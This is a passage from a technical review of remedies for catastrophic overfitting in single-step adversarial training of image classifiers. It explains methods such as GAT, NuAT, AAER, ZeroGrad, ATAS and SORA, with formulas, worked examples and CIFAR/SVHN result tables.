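*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) concluded from experiments with a simple network that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary. Penalties that ignore the shape of the loss and instead limit how much the attack changes the network's outputs could therefore also work.

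Guided adversarial training, or GAT, comes from Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*. Its penalty is the squared distance between the outputs for the clean image and for the attacked one:

$$\big\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big\|_2^2$$

GAT adds this term to the classification loss when it computes the attack, which gives the attack a better direction, and then trains the model to reduce it. The attack has to start from a random point because the distance is at its minimum of zero at δ = 0, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't affect the attack's direction.

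The same group's NuAT, from 2021, measures the change over a whole batch. It puts the output differences into a matrix M with one row per image and one column per class, and penalizes the nuclear norm of M, which is the sum of its singular values:

$$\|M\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(M)$$

The nuclear norm depends on how the output differences in a batch relate to each other. With two images and two classes, if the attack changes both images' outputs by (1, 0), the singular values are √2 and 0, and the norm is 1.41. If it changes one by (1, 0) and the other by (0, 1), both singular values are 1 and the norm is 2, although the squared distances add up to 2 in both cases. NuAT therefore penalizes changes more when they spread over many directions. Pan describes the term as penalizing concentration in a few directions, which contradicts this calculation.

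De Jorge and colleagues measured both methods at three budgets. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (Lin, Yu and Liu, 2024) reproduces those results and adds new ones for logit pairing, an older penalty that also uses squared distances between outputs. Each cell below gives CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean images, then under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

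| Method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 76.75% / 50.98% | 80.44% / 14.93% | 82.17% / 1.25% |
| NuAT | 73.22% / 50.10% | 74.38% / 17.54% | 80.10% / 3.29% |
| RS-FGSM with logit pairing | 85.15% / 46.59% | 92.14% / 0.02% | 90.48% / 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 80.48% / 47.91% | 71.30% / 36.23% | 62.96% / 27.14% |

At 8/255, GAT and NuAT were about as robust under this attack as PGD-10 training, which reached 50.67% in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. Both had lower clean accuracy than PGD-10's 80.55%. At larger budgets, their robustness collapsed while their clean accuracy rose.

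The hump-shaped loss example shows why an output penalty can miss a collapse. The classifier gives the same probabilities at the image and at the FGSM example, so the penalty is zero. But the classifier is wrong at the point halfway between them, where the loss is 2.1. ELLE can detect this error, which a penalty on only the two endpoints misses.

An output penalty can detect a collapse in which the perturbation helps the network recognize the label, as in the self-fitting that He and colleagues observed. *Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) instead applied penalties to the difference between the network's internal features for clean and attacked images, and these could either mitigate the collapse or bring it on.

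Combining the two kinds of penalty works better than an output penalty alone. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues added ELLE-A to GAT at 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.54% to 13.83%. This was still well below the 20.59% that N-FGSM reached without any penalty.

NuAT is also sensitive to the dataset. Pan reports that it reached 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where GradAlign reached 25.37%. Pan's own method combines a nuclear-norm penalty with squared distances, and the best nuclear-norm weight on CIFAR-10 was 4. On CIFAR-100, the same weight gave 11.20%, while a weight of 1.25 and a larger weight on the squared distances gave 27.15%. This suggests that the best nuclear-norm weight for CIFAR-10 is too high for CIFAR-100.

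### AAER: penalizing attacks that lower the loss

An attack step should raise the loss. Lin and colleagues define an abnormal adversarial example as one for which the step lowers it:

$$\ell(x+\eta+\delta,\, y;\, \theta) < \ell(x+\eta,\, y;\, \theta)$$

Here η is the random start and δ is the gradient step. They counted these abnormal examples while training with RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. A few appeared before the collapse. During the collapse, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly 0% within 18 batches, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70. The outputs of abnormal examples began to change sharply one epoch before those of normal examples.

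Leaving the abnormal examples out of training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Lin and colleagues therefore added a penalty, abnormal adversarial examples regularization or AAER. Take a batch of m images, of which n are abnormal. Let D_abn be the average squared distance between the outputs before and after the step for abnormal examples, and D_norm the same average for normal ones. With their first weight λ₁ set to 1, the value they chose for their main comparisons, the penalty simplifies to

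$$\frac{\lambda_2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(\ell(x_i+\eta_i)-\ell(x_i+\eta_i+\delta_i),\,0\big) \;+\; \lambda_3\,\frac{n}{m}\,\max\big(D_{\text{abn}} - D_{\text{norm}},\,0\big)$$

The first term penalizes any fall in the loss. The second penalizes abnormal examples only if their outputs change more than those of normal examples, whereas GAT penalizes every change. The share n/m strengthens the second term as abnormal examples become more common.

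AAER needs no extra attack and no double backpropagation, since FGSM training already computes the outputs before and after the attack step. An epoch took 11.2 seconds with AAER, compared with 11.0 for RS-FGSM and 36.1 for GradAlign.

The ablation at 16/255, with RS-FGSM as the base, shows which parts matter:

| Parts of the penalty | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of abnormal examples only | 75.14% | 0.00% |
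| Fall in loss only | 77.22% | 0.00% |
| Change in outputs only | 13.61% | 9.77% |
| Share and fall in loss | 76.19% | 0.00% |
| Share and change in outputs | 56.65% | 23.29% |
| Fall in loss and change in outputs | 16.68% | 12.56% |
| All three | 64.56% | 23.87% |

The share can't be used alone because it is a count. A tiny change in the weights almost never alters a count, so its gradient is zero and can't guide training. The change in outputs has most of the effect, but unless the share scales it down, it is so strong that the network barely learns to classify. The fall in loss adds little robustness but raises clean accuracy by 8 points.

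The hump-shaped example helps explain why penalizing the fall in loss doesn't prevent the collapse. The FGSM step leaves the loss unchanged at 0.1, so the example isn't abnormal even though the attack has failed.

The full penalty prevented the collapse in every setting Lin and colleagues tried, including plain FGSM without a random start. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
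|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 43.17% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| RS-FGSM with AAER | 43.22% | 26.75% | 17.03% |
| N-FGSM | 44.43% | 30.32% | 19.06% |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 44.79% | 30.76% | 20.18% |
| GradAlign | 44.82% | 30.05% | 19.60% |
| PGD-10 training | 46.95% | 33.30% | 22.29% |

AAER prevents catastrophic overfitting in RS-FGSM, but the resulting network is less robust than one trained with N-FGSM and no penalty. N-FGSM with AAER matches or slightly beats GradAlign in about a third of the training time. The gain over N-FGSM alone is at most 1.1 points, less than N-FGSM's standard deviation across seeds at 16/255. At 32/255, N-FGSM with AAER reached 8.46% accuracy, below the 10% that always predicting the same class would get.

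A more serious drawback is that the weights need tuning. Lin and colleagues chose different ones for each dataset, budget and base method. With RS-FGSM at 16/255, training collapsed when λ₃ was 2.25 but not when it was 3.25. In the benchmark that Pan cites, N-FGSM with AAER reached 47.38% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 47.77% for N-FGSM alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM with AAER averaged 8.74%, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, compared with 18.79% for N-FGSM alone.

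### Can an output penalty reward gradient masking?

GAT and NuAT compare the model's outputs on the attacked image with its outputs on the clean image. FGSM-PGI and AAER compare them with the outputs at the attack's starting point instead. Pan calls this reference point the anchor and argues for using the clean image, because a penalty anchored at the starting point can encourage gradient masking.

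To see why, let s be the starting point and g the gradient of the loss there. The attack moves from s by ε · sign(g), so the change in outputs is approximately

$$f\big(s + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)\big) - f(s) \;\approx\; \varepsilon\, J\, \text{sign}(g)$$

where J holds the derivatives of the outputs at s. A network can make this small by becoming less sensitive in every direction, which is real robustness. It can also reshape the loss so that g points in a harmless direction, while other directions remain dangerous. The penalty is equally small in both cases, and the second is gradient masking.

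The clean image is a more independent reference because neither the random start nor the network's gradient affects it. But a comparison with the clean image can also miss problems. Suppose an output is 0 for the clean image, and the attack starts 4 brightness levels away and ends 8 levels away. The two rows below give different possible outputs at those points.

| Output at the start | Output at the end | Penalty with a clean anchor | Penalty with a starting-point anchor |
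|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

In the first row, the penalty anchored at the starting point misses a large change that occurs before the gradient step. In the second, the penalty anchored at the clean image misses a hump between the image and the end of the attack. Each penalty checks only two points, so neither can rule out masking.

The published runs only partly support Pan's claim that anchoring at the starting point destroyed the robust solution. One run with that anchor reached 49.85% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, close to the 50.19% of Pan's clean-anchored method with the same seed number. FGSM-PGI, which also uses a starting-point anchor, averaged 49.89% in the benchmark. Three other runs without the clean-image outputs fell to between 5% and 8%, but they also used a higher penalty weight, so the anchor may not have been the cause.

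Pan's clean-anchored method was itself prone to masking and collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs before Pan added a rule for resetting the weights. In one of the collapsed runs, clean accuracy rose to 92.58%, and robustness was 25.62% under 50-step PGD but only 7.57% under AutoAttack. The clean anchor may reduce the risk of masking, but it doesn't remove it.

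## Does changing the attack step, or leaving some pixels alone, prevent the collapse?

Some remedies change the attack itself, either by leaving some pixel values unmoved or by choosing how far to move them, whereas penalties keep the attack and change what the network learns from it. Most remedies that change the attack prevent the collapse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, often with almost no extra computation. But several have a setting that needs retuning for each dataset, and one of the methods collapsed on CIFAR-100.

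### A collapsed network resists only some step lengths

A properly robust network becomes steadily less accurate as the attack's step gets longer, but a collapsed network doesn't follow this pattern. In *SORA*, the accuracy of one collapsed network dropped sharply when FGSM moved every pixel value by 2/255 but stayed unexpectedly high at 6/255. Its accuracy also dropped sharply for some steps taken against the gradient, which should make an image easier to classify. *SORA* calls this dependence on particular step lengths epsilon overfitting.

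*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) had already found the same pattern when it tested networks with 20%, 60% and 100% of the full FGSM perturbation. After a collapse, the shorter perturbations fooled the network more often than the full one.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, measured how often a network misclassifies an image partway along the FGSM step. They took images that the network classified correctly both before and after the full step, and tested 100 points along it. They defined distortion as the share of these images misclassified at one or more of those points. In a 200-epoch run of RS-FGSM, distortion appeared around epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD fell. It disappeared between about epochs 45 and 72, and robustness returned. Then the network collapsed again and did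 not recover. No distortion appeared during PGD-2 training.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the fixed length of the step causes the collapse, not its direction. Other researchers blame the direction, or at least the part of it that comes from very small gradients.

### ZeroGrad and MultiGrad

FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry of 0.001 moves its pixel value as far as an entry of 10. A tiny change in the weights can turn 0.001 into −0.001, which flips that pixel value's perturbation from +ε to −ε. *ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, 2021) proposed two attacks that ignore such unreliable entries.

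ZeroGrad modifies RS-FGSM as follows:

1. Start from uniform noise within the budget and compute the gradient there.
2. Rank the gradient entries by absolute value and set the smallest to zero. The setting q is the fraction to remove.
3. Move the remaining pixel values by 2ε in the direction of their gradient signs, then clip the perturbation to the budget.

The pixel values that move all end at the edge of the budget, and the others keep their starting noise.

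MultiGrad looks for unreliable signs directly:

1. Draw several random starts, usually three, and compute the gradient at each.
2. Find the pixel values whose gradient has the same sign at every start.
3. Move those by ε from their original values and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

The table applies both methods to an image with five pixel values and a budget of 8 brightness levels. ZeroGrad uses only the first start. With q = 0.4, it removes two of the five entries.

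| Pixel value | Noise at start 1 | Gradients at starts 1, 2 and 3 | ZeroGrad's change | MultiGrad's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5, 4, 6 | +8 | +8 |
| B | −6 | −4, −5, −3 | −8 | −8 |
| C | 2 | 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 | +2 | 0 |
| D | 5 | −2, −1, 1 | −8 | 0 |
| E | −7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | −7 | +8 |

ZeroGrad and MultiGrad both move A and B and leave C alone. They differ on D, which has a fairly large gradient of uncertain sign, and on E, which has a small but consistent one. Golgooni and colleagues designed MultiGrad because some small gradients are reliable, so ZeroGrad may discard useful perturbations.

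Ignoring small gradients barely weakens the attack if the loss is nearly linear. With the gradient at start 1, a step of 8 levels on all five pixel values should raise the loss by 8 × 11.4 = 91.2. If the step leaves C and E unchanged, the loss should still rise by 88.

### Why small gradients might matter

Golgooni and colleagues also argue mathematically that the weight update can become huge as training approaches a minimum. The perturbation depends on the weights through the gradient's sign, and the derivative of the sign is infinite where a gradient entry crosses zero. In their CIFAR-10 run, the weights did change sharply in the epoch of the collapse.

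The argument has a gap. FGSM training treats the perturbation as a constant when it updates the weights, so the infinite derivative never enters an update. The weights do jump, but the jump could be part of the collapse rather than its cause.

*SORA* gives a more convincing reason, based on curvature. Suppose for simplicity that the curvature acts on each pixel value separately. Moving pixel value i by ε in the direction of its gradient sign then changes the loss by

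$$\varepsilon\,|g_i| + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2 H_{ii}$$

where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. If H_ii is negative, the step lowers the loss whenever |g_i| is less than ½ε|H_ii|. Pixel values with small gradients meet this condition most easily. They can therefore help produce the abnormal adversarial examples that AAER penalizes.

The hump-shaped loss from the start of the report is at this limit. Its slope at the image is 1 and its second derivative is −¼, so a step of 8 levels changes the loss by 8 − ½ · 64 · ¼ = 0. With a smaller slope and the same curvature, the step would lower the loss. In a real network, the effect of changing one pixel value also depends on the other pixel values, so the condition is only a rough guide.

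### What leaving pixels unmoved achieves

The original experiments used an 18-layer network and a budget of 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM, step 1.25ε | 84.32% / 45.10% | 49.33% / 0.00% | – |
| RS-FGSM, shorter step | – | 56.94% / 23.78% | 92.25% / 38.73% |
| ZeroGrad | 81.61% / 47.55% | 53.70% / 25.08% | 88.36% / 39.42% |
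| MultiGrad | 81.38% / 47.85% | 53.32% / 25.31% | 90.25% / 43.66% |
| GradAlign | 81.00% / 47.58% | 51.92% / 24.52% | 92.36% / 42.08% |
| PGD-10 training | 81.88% / 50.04% | 51.29% / 26.79% | 91.92% / 52.08% |

ZeroGrad and MultiGrad roughly matched GradAlign on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ZeroGrad took almost exactly as long as RS-FGSM. MultiGrad took about twice as long on one graphics card, though it can compute its gradients in parallel.

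On CIFAR-10, ZeroGrad prevented the collapse by leaving 35% of the pixel values at their starting noise. Without this, the method would be RS-FGSM with a step size of 16/255, which left Wong and colleagues with 0.00% robust accuracy.

Golgooni and colleagues checked whether ZeroGrad works merely by making the perturbation smaller. With q = 0.35, the average absolute change should be 0.65 × 8 + 0.35 × 4 = 6.6 brightness levels, and they measured 6.5. For RS-FGSM, they measured 6.8 with a step of 1.25ε and 6.0 with a step of ε. ZeroGrad's perturbations are between these in size, but its robust accuracy was about 2 points higher than RS-FGSM's with either step, so size alone doesn't explain the result. It is less clear that small gradients are the right ones to ignore, and a run that left a random 35% of the pixel values unmoved would help to settle this.

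ZeroGrad's main weakness is that q has to be tuned for each dataset. The published values are 0.35 for CIFAR-10, 0.45 for CIFAR-100 and 0.7 for SVHN. Golgooni and colleagues suggest that SVHN needs a higher value because much of each photograph is background. Setting q too high also reduces robustness. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell from 48.00% at q = 0.3 to 45.98% at q = 0.5. The best choice is the lowest q that avoids the collapse, and finding it takes trial runs. MultiGrad was less sensitive to its number of random starts, with accuracy between 47.8% and 48.4% for two to five starts.

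The SVHN results are weaker than they look. ZeroGrad's robustness declined during training, so Golgooni and colleagues tested the ZeroGrad and MultiGrad checkpoints with the best validation accuracy, whereas the GradAlign figures match those that Andriushchenko and Flammarion published without early stopping. AutoAttack reduced MultiGrad's accuracy to 38.20% and ZeroGrad's to 30.07%, which is more than 9 points below ZeroGrad's PGD result.

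### Testing several lengths along the step

If a collapsed network fails partway along the FGSM step, training can look for the failure there. The method of Kim and colleagues does this in four steps:

1. Compute the perturbation as in RS-FGSM.
2. Divide it into c equal parts and classify the image at the end of each part.
3. Train on the shortest perturbation that the network misclassifies. If it already misclassifies the clean image, train on that.
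4. If the network classifies every point correctly, train on the full perturbation.

In the hump-shaped example, with c = 4, the method tests changes of 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels. At 2 levels, the loss is 1.6 and the correct class has a probability of about 20%, so the network trains there. The method finds an error this way, but it doesn't look for the highest loss, which is at 4 levels. The checks need only forward passes, which take less computation and memory than extra gradients.

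Early in training, the network misclassifies most clean images, so the average perturbation starts near zero and then grows. To test whether this gradual increase alone prevents the collapse, Kim and colleagues ran RS-FGSM with every image's perturbation set to that epoch's average size. Training still collapsed, so it matters how the size is chosen for each image, not just what the average is.

They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with three seeds:

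| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 84.5% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| GradAlign | 83.9% | 30.9% | 13.6 |
| Step checking, c = 3 | 87.7% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| PGD-2 training | 86.6% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| PGD-7 training | 84.4% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

Step checking prevented the collapse and had the highest clean accuracy in the table. It was less robust than PGD-2 training, which took only slightly longer. Even the multi-step results are low for CIFAR-10, probably because of robust overfitting in such a long run. On the training images, step checking reached almost 100% accuracy under PGD-7.

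The method later failed on CIFAR-100. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022), two networks trained with it had accuracies of 1.09% and 0.00% under AutoAttack. One likely reason is that the method only checks points along a single line from the image, and a network can classify all of those points correctly and still be vulnerable in other directions.

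### Shorter steps for images with large gradients

Huang and colleagues asked whether some images are more likely than others to cause the collapse. They trained a ResNet-18 with RS-FGSM, averaged the length of each image's input gradient over the run, and sorted the images into ten equal groups by this average.

In a new run with a step of 14/255, long enough to cause a collapse, the loss became distorted first around the images with the largest gradients. Huang and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of the images, giving each network the same number of weight updates. No subset caused a collapse at a step of 10/255. As they lengthened the step, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first.

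Their method, ATAS, therefore gives such images shorter steps. For each image, it keeps a running average v of the squared gradient length and sets

$$v \leftarrow \beta v + (1-\beta)\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt{v}}$$

With the CIFAR settings of β = 0.5, c = 0.01 and γ/c = 16/255, an image with almost no gradient gets a step of nearly 16/255. The step falls to 8/255 when √v is 0.01 and to 4/255 when it is 0.03. The rule adds almost no computation because the attack already computes the gradient.

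ATAS also starts each image from its perturbation in the previous epoch, because a short step from random noise could not reach the edge of the budget. This idea comes from ATTA, an older method with a fixed step. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset and network | RS-FGSM | Step checking | ATTA | ATAS | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 42.95% | 37.06% | 42.51% | 45.38% | 45.97% |
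| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.00% | 38.82% | 46.84% | 48.72% | 51.27% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 19.73% | 1.09% | 21.03% | 22.62% | 23.04% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 24.42% | 25.03% | 27.11% |

ATAS came within 0.6 points of PGD-10 training on the smaller network. But ATTA, which has no adaptive step, also avoided the collapse in all four settings, so these results can't show that the adaptive step prevents it. The adaptive step added 0.6 to 2.9 points of robustness.

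Huang and colleagues provide better evidence in a separate experiment, in which they added the adaptive step, but not the remembered start, to RS-FGSM and trained the WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The network no longer collapsed, even though the average step was 10.8/255, longer than the fixed 8/255 step in the run that collapsed. Shortening the step for the right images seems to allow longer steps for the others without collapse.

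They also prove that adapting the step speeds up convergence, but only for a loss that is convex in the weights and concave in the pixels. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, and the algorithm in the proof moves along the raw gradient instead of its sign.

ATAS shortens the step when the gradient is large, which is unnecessary if the loss is steep but perfectly linear. The rule can still work because steepness and curvature tend to appear together. In the collapse that Kim and colleagues recorded, for example, the squared gradient length rose to about 35 times its earlier value.

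### Estimating the best length from curvature

SORA adapts the step to the curvature along the attack. Its formula comes from a quadratic approximation of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the starting point and p its sign. After a step of length α in the direction p, the loss is approximately

$$\ell(\alpha) = \ell(0) + \alpha\,\|g\|_1 + \tfrac12\,\alpha^2\, p^\top H p$$

since the product of g and its own signs is ‖g‖₁, the sum of its absolute entries. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the length with the highest loss:

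$$\alpha^* = -\frac{\|g\|_1}{p^\top H p}$$

Computing H would take far too long, but training already supplies what is needed. To update the weights, it runs a backward pass at the attacked image. Extending that pass by one layer gives the input gradient g′ there. For a quadratic loss, g′ = g + αHp, and therefore

$$p^\top H p = \frac{p^\top g' - \|g\|_1}{\alpha} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-v}, \qquad v = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

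The agreement value v is the slope at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start. If v is 0, the step has ended at the top of the curve, and the formula leaves the step length unchanged. If v is negative, the step has gone too far. If v is 1 or more, the loss is still rising at least as steeply as at the start, so the best choice is the longest step allowed.

In the hump-shaped example, the slope is 1 at the image and −1 after 8 levels, so v = −1. The formula gives 8/2 = 4 levels, which is where the hump peaks.

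SORA makes one important change to this formula. It replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and caps the result at 2ε. With ε = 8/255, the cap is 16/255, or 0.063. The published settings give these steps:

| Agreement v | 0.02/(1 − v) | In brightness levels | Longest step SORA uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.025 | 6.4 | 6.4/255 |
| 0.6 | 0.050 | 12.8 | 12.8/255 |
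| 0.7 | 0.067 | 17.0 | 16/255 (cap) |

The constant makes the rule choose smaller steps than the derivation implies. If a step of 12/255 gives v = 0.2, the quadratic formula yields a new step of 15/255, but SORA uses 6.4/255. In the hump-shaped example, SORA would choose about 2.6 levels instead of 4. The network is still wrong at 2.6 levels, so the attack still finds an error.

For each batch, the method works as follows:

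1. Add uniform noise within the budget and compute the gradient at the noisy image.
2. For every pixel value, draw a separate step length between zero and α*, and move by that amount in the direction of the gradient sign.
3. Clip the image to valid brightness values, but don't clip the perturbation to the budget.
4. Update the weights, and add the new agreement value to a running average with a weight of 0.05.
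5. Compute α* for the next batch from this average.

The step therefore depends on earlier batches and slightly older weights. *SORA* justifies this by arguing that the weights change little between updates and that the collapse affects nearly all images together. But in Pan's batch-by-batch record, some images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image, so a single limit for the whole batch may miss the first signs of collapse. ATAS can respond to individual images, but it measures steepness instead of curvature.

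### Which part of SORA prevents the collapse?

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step throughout training, except in a few early batches. By the formula, this means v stayed above about 0.68. Because the adaptive rule was almost inactive, the random start and random step lengths must account for most of SORA's success on that dataset.

The cap had a larger effect. Raising it from 1.5ε to 2.5ε increased CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.70% to 49.36%, but lowered clean accuracy from 83.97% to 75.87%. De Jorge and colleagues had found a similar trade-off when they lengthened the step in N-FGSM.

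On PathMNIST, the medical dataset, SORA adjusted the step continually. The ablation there shows how much this matters:

| Version | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SORA | 84.69% | 57.51% | 45.56% |
| Without random step lengths | 85.67% | 58.89% | 45.35% |
| With clamped steps | 86.82% | 52.02% | 34.08% |
| Without the adaptive step | 89.93% | 28.30% | 17.23% |

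Removing the adaptive step lowered accuracy under PGD-10 by 28 points. Removing the random step lengths lowered it by only 0.2 points, which is surprising if overfitting to one step length causes the collapse. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the random start and the changing limit still vary the perturbations without random step lengths. But the two results suggest that choosing a suitable length matters more than varying it from pixel to pixel.

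The constant in the numerator also matters on PathMNIST. With the other settings fixed, accuracy under PGD-10 was 44.01% for a numerator of 0.01, 45.56% for 0.02 and 19.90% for 0.05. At 0.05, the step reaches its cap whenever v is above about 0.2, so the rule rarely shortens it. On CIFAR-10, all three values gave between 48.2% and 48.8%. SORA's settings worked without retuning on the other datasets in its experiments, but its developers chose the numerator and the averaging weight on PathMNIST, so the ablation uses the dataset that best suits those choices.

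### An early warning that costs almost nothing

The two gradients that SORA uses also give a way to monitor training. PertAlign is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{PertAlign} = \cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x+\eta),\; \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta+\delta)\big)$$

Here η is the random start and δ is the attack step. PertAlign is close to 1 when the loss is nearly linear along the attack and falls towards 0 during a collapse. Unlike the agreement value v, it does not depend on the gradients' lengths. If the gradient doubles in length without changing direction, PertAlign stays at 1 while v rises to 2.

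In the FGSM run that *SORA* tracked batch by batch, PertAlign began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. With the usual batches of 128 images, that is about an eighth of an epoch of warning. The share of abnormal adversarial examples and ELLE's measure of nonlinearity changed later than PertAlign did.

Gradient alignment at random points began to fall at the same batch as PertAlign, although *SORA* presents PertAlign as an earlier signal than existing ones. PertAlign's advantage is that it takes little extra computation, since training has already computed almost everything it needs. It can run on every batch, whereas a test once per epoch would usually miss such a short warning.

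### Adapting the norm of the attack

ZeroGrad either moves a pixel value fully or leaves it alone. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, use a gradual version. They limit the perturbation's ℓp norm instead of its largest entry, which leads to the single-step attack

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

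When p is infinite, q is 1 and the attack is FGSM. When p is 2, each pixel value changes in proportion to its gradient. For p between 2 and infinity, pixel values with smaller gradients still move less, but the difference shrinks as p grows. A pixel value whose gradient is 50 times smaller than another's moves 14% as far with p = 3 and 68% as far with p = 11.

No fixed p worked well everywhere. Values of 2 and 4 prevented the collapse at 8/255 but gave only 20–40% accuracy under PGD. Training collapsed on CIFAR-10 at high values of p, from somewhere between 16 and 32, and on CIFAR-100 from 16. Mehouachi and Jabari therefore choose p separately for each image, using a measure of how many pixel values carry most of the gradient:

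$$\text{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

This participation ratio is 1 if a single entry is nonzero and equals the number of pixel values if all entries are the same size. For the five gradients at start 1 in the ZeroGrad example, it is 11.4²/45.1, or about 2.9. When the gradient is concentrated in a few pixel values, the method lowers p. In an FGSM run, the participation ratio fell sharply as the collapse began. This fits their view that concentrated gradients cause the collapse, but doesn't prove it.

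Lowering p also shortens the perturbation. For a CIFAR-10 image with p = 32, the root mean square change is at most 3072^(−1/32) ε = 0.78ε, compared with 0.89ε for RS-FGSM. Part of the benefit may therefore come from smaller perturbations.

The adaptive version did not collapse in 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet at 6/255, it reached 19.79% accuracy under PGD. De Jorge and colleagues had reported 17.12% for N-FGSM, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion had reached 20.6% with plain FGSM at the same budget, so this is modest evidence of an improvement. Mehouachi and Jabari emphasize that their method needs neither noise nor a penalty, but their best AutoAttack result on CIFAR-10, 49.62%, comes from a version that adds a noisy start and a consistency term.

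## Can training be stopped or repaired when the collapse begins?

The remedies described so far change training from the first batch to prevent the collapse. Another approach is to check for the collapse with a stronger attack and, once it starts, either stop training or undo the damage. Stopping is simple and takes little compute, but it usually leaves the network undertrained. Repair lets training continue, and some repairs have restored collapsed networks to nearly the robustness of networks that never collapsed. Stopping and repair both fail if the check misses the collapse.

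### Early stopping

Wong and colleagues proposed the following procedure:

1. At the end of each epoch, attack one batch of training images with five-step PGD.
2. If accuracy under this attack suddenly drops, stop training.
3. Keep the weights from before the drop.

A collapsed network loses its robustness on the training images too, so the collapse can be detected without held-out data. The table shows how much robust accuracy early stopping preserved on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Both methods that were stopped early had 0.00% robust accuracy when trained to the end.

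| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from random noise, step 16/255, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 |
| FGSM from random noise, step 10/255, full run | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |

The stopped networks kept most of their robustness, but their clean accuracy was about 13 points lower than the full run's. The learning rate probably explains much of this gap, since networks usually gain a lot of accuracy as it falls towards the end of a run. The first stopped run ended after about 64% of the usual time, when the learning rate was still above half its peak.

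Results from Li and colleagues support this explanation. In their 25 long runs of RS-FGSM, the first cut in the learning rate came at epoch 50. Networks that collapsed before the cut had poor accuracy even at their best, while those that collapsed after it had already become more robust than networks from complete 30-epoch runs. Early stopping therefore works much better if the collapse comes late.

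Early stopping works worse at larger perturbation budgets. At 16/255, RS-FGSM with early stopping fell 8 points short of PGD-10 training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that early stopping has limited use because it often lowers clean accuracy.

### The check needs a strong attack

A five-step PGD attack was enough to reveal the collapses that Wong and colleagues saw, but a shorter attack can miss a collapse. Pan's collapsing network had 86% accuracy against a three-step attack, so early stopping based on that attack would never have halted training, and saving the weights with the highest score would have saved a collapsed network.

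Tracking PGD accuracy for a sudden drop is a better way to detect the collapse than comparing FGSM accuracy with PGD accuracy. Pan found gaps of 15 points between the two in healthy runs, so a gap is not a reliable sign of collapse.

One check per epoch is enough for early stopping because the earlier weights are already saved, but a repair may need to start before the next check. PertAlign, from *SORA*, could give a warning between checks with little extra compute. Pan found another possible early sign in two runs. The variance of the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions rose 150- to 280-fold over the last 3,000 batches (about eight epochs) before the collapse, though part of that rise may reflect the cosine's final fall.

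### Recovery by a short spell of PGD training

Li and colleagues had shown that a few batches of PGD training can restore a collapsed network. They turned this into a training method based on RS-FGSM:

1. Every 20 batches, measure accuracy under PGD on one randomly chosen batch of held-out images.
2. If it is more than 10 points below the previous reading, use PGD-10 training for the next 20 batches.
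3. Otherwise, continue with RS-FGSM.

An accuracy reading from one batch is noisy. If the batch has 128 images and the true accuracy is 45%, the standard deviation is 4.4 points for each reading and 6.2 points for the difference between two readings. A healthy network would seem to drop by more than 10 points about once in 18 checks, or roughly once per epoch. These false alarms do little harm because they only add some PGD training.

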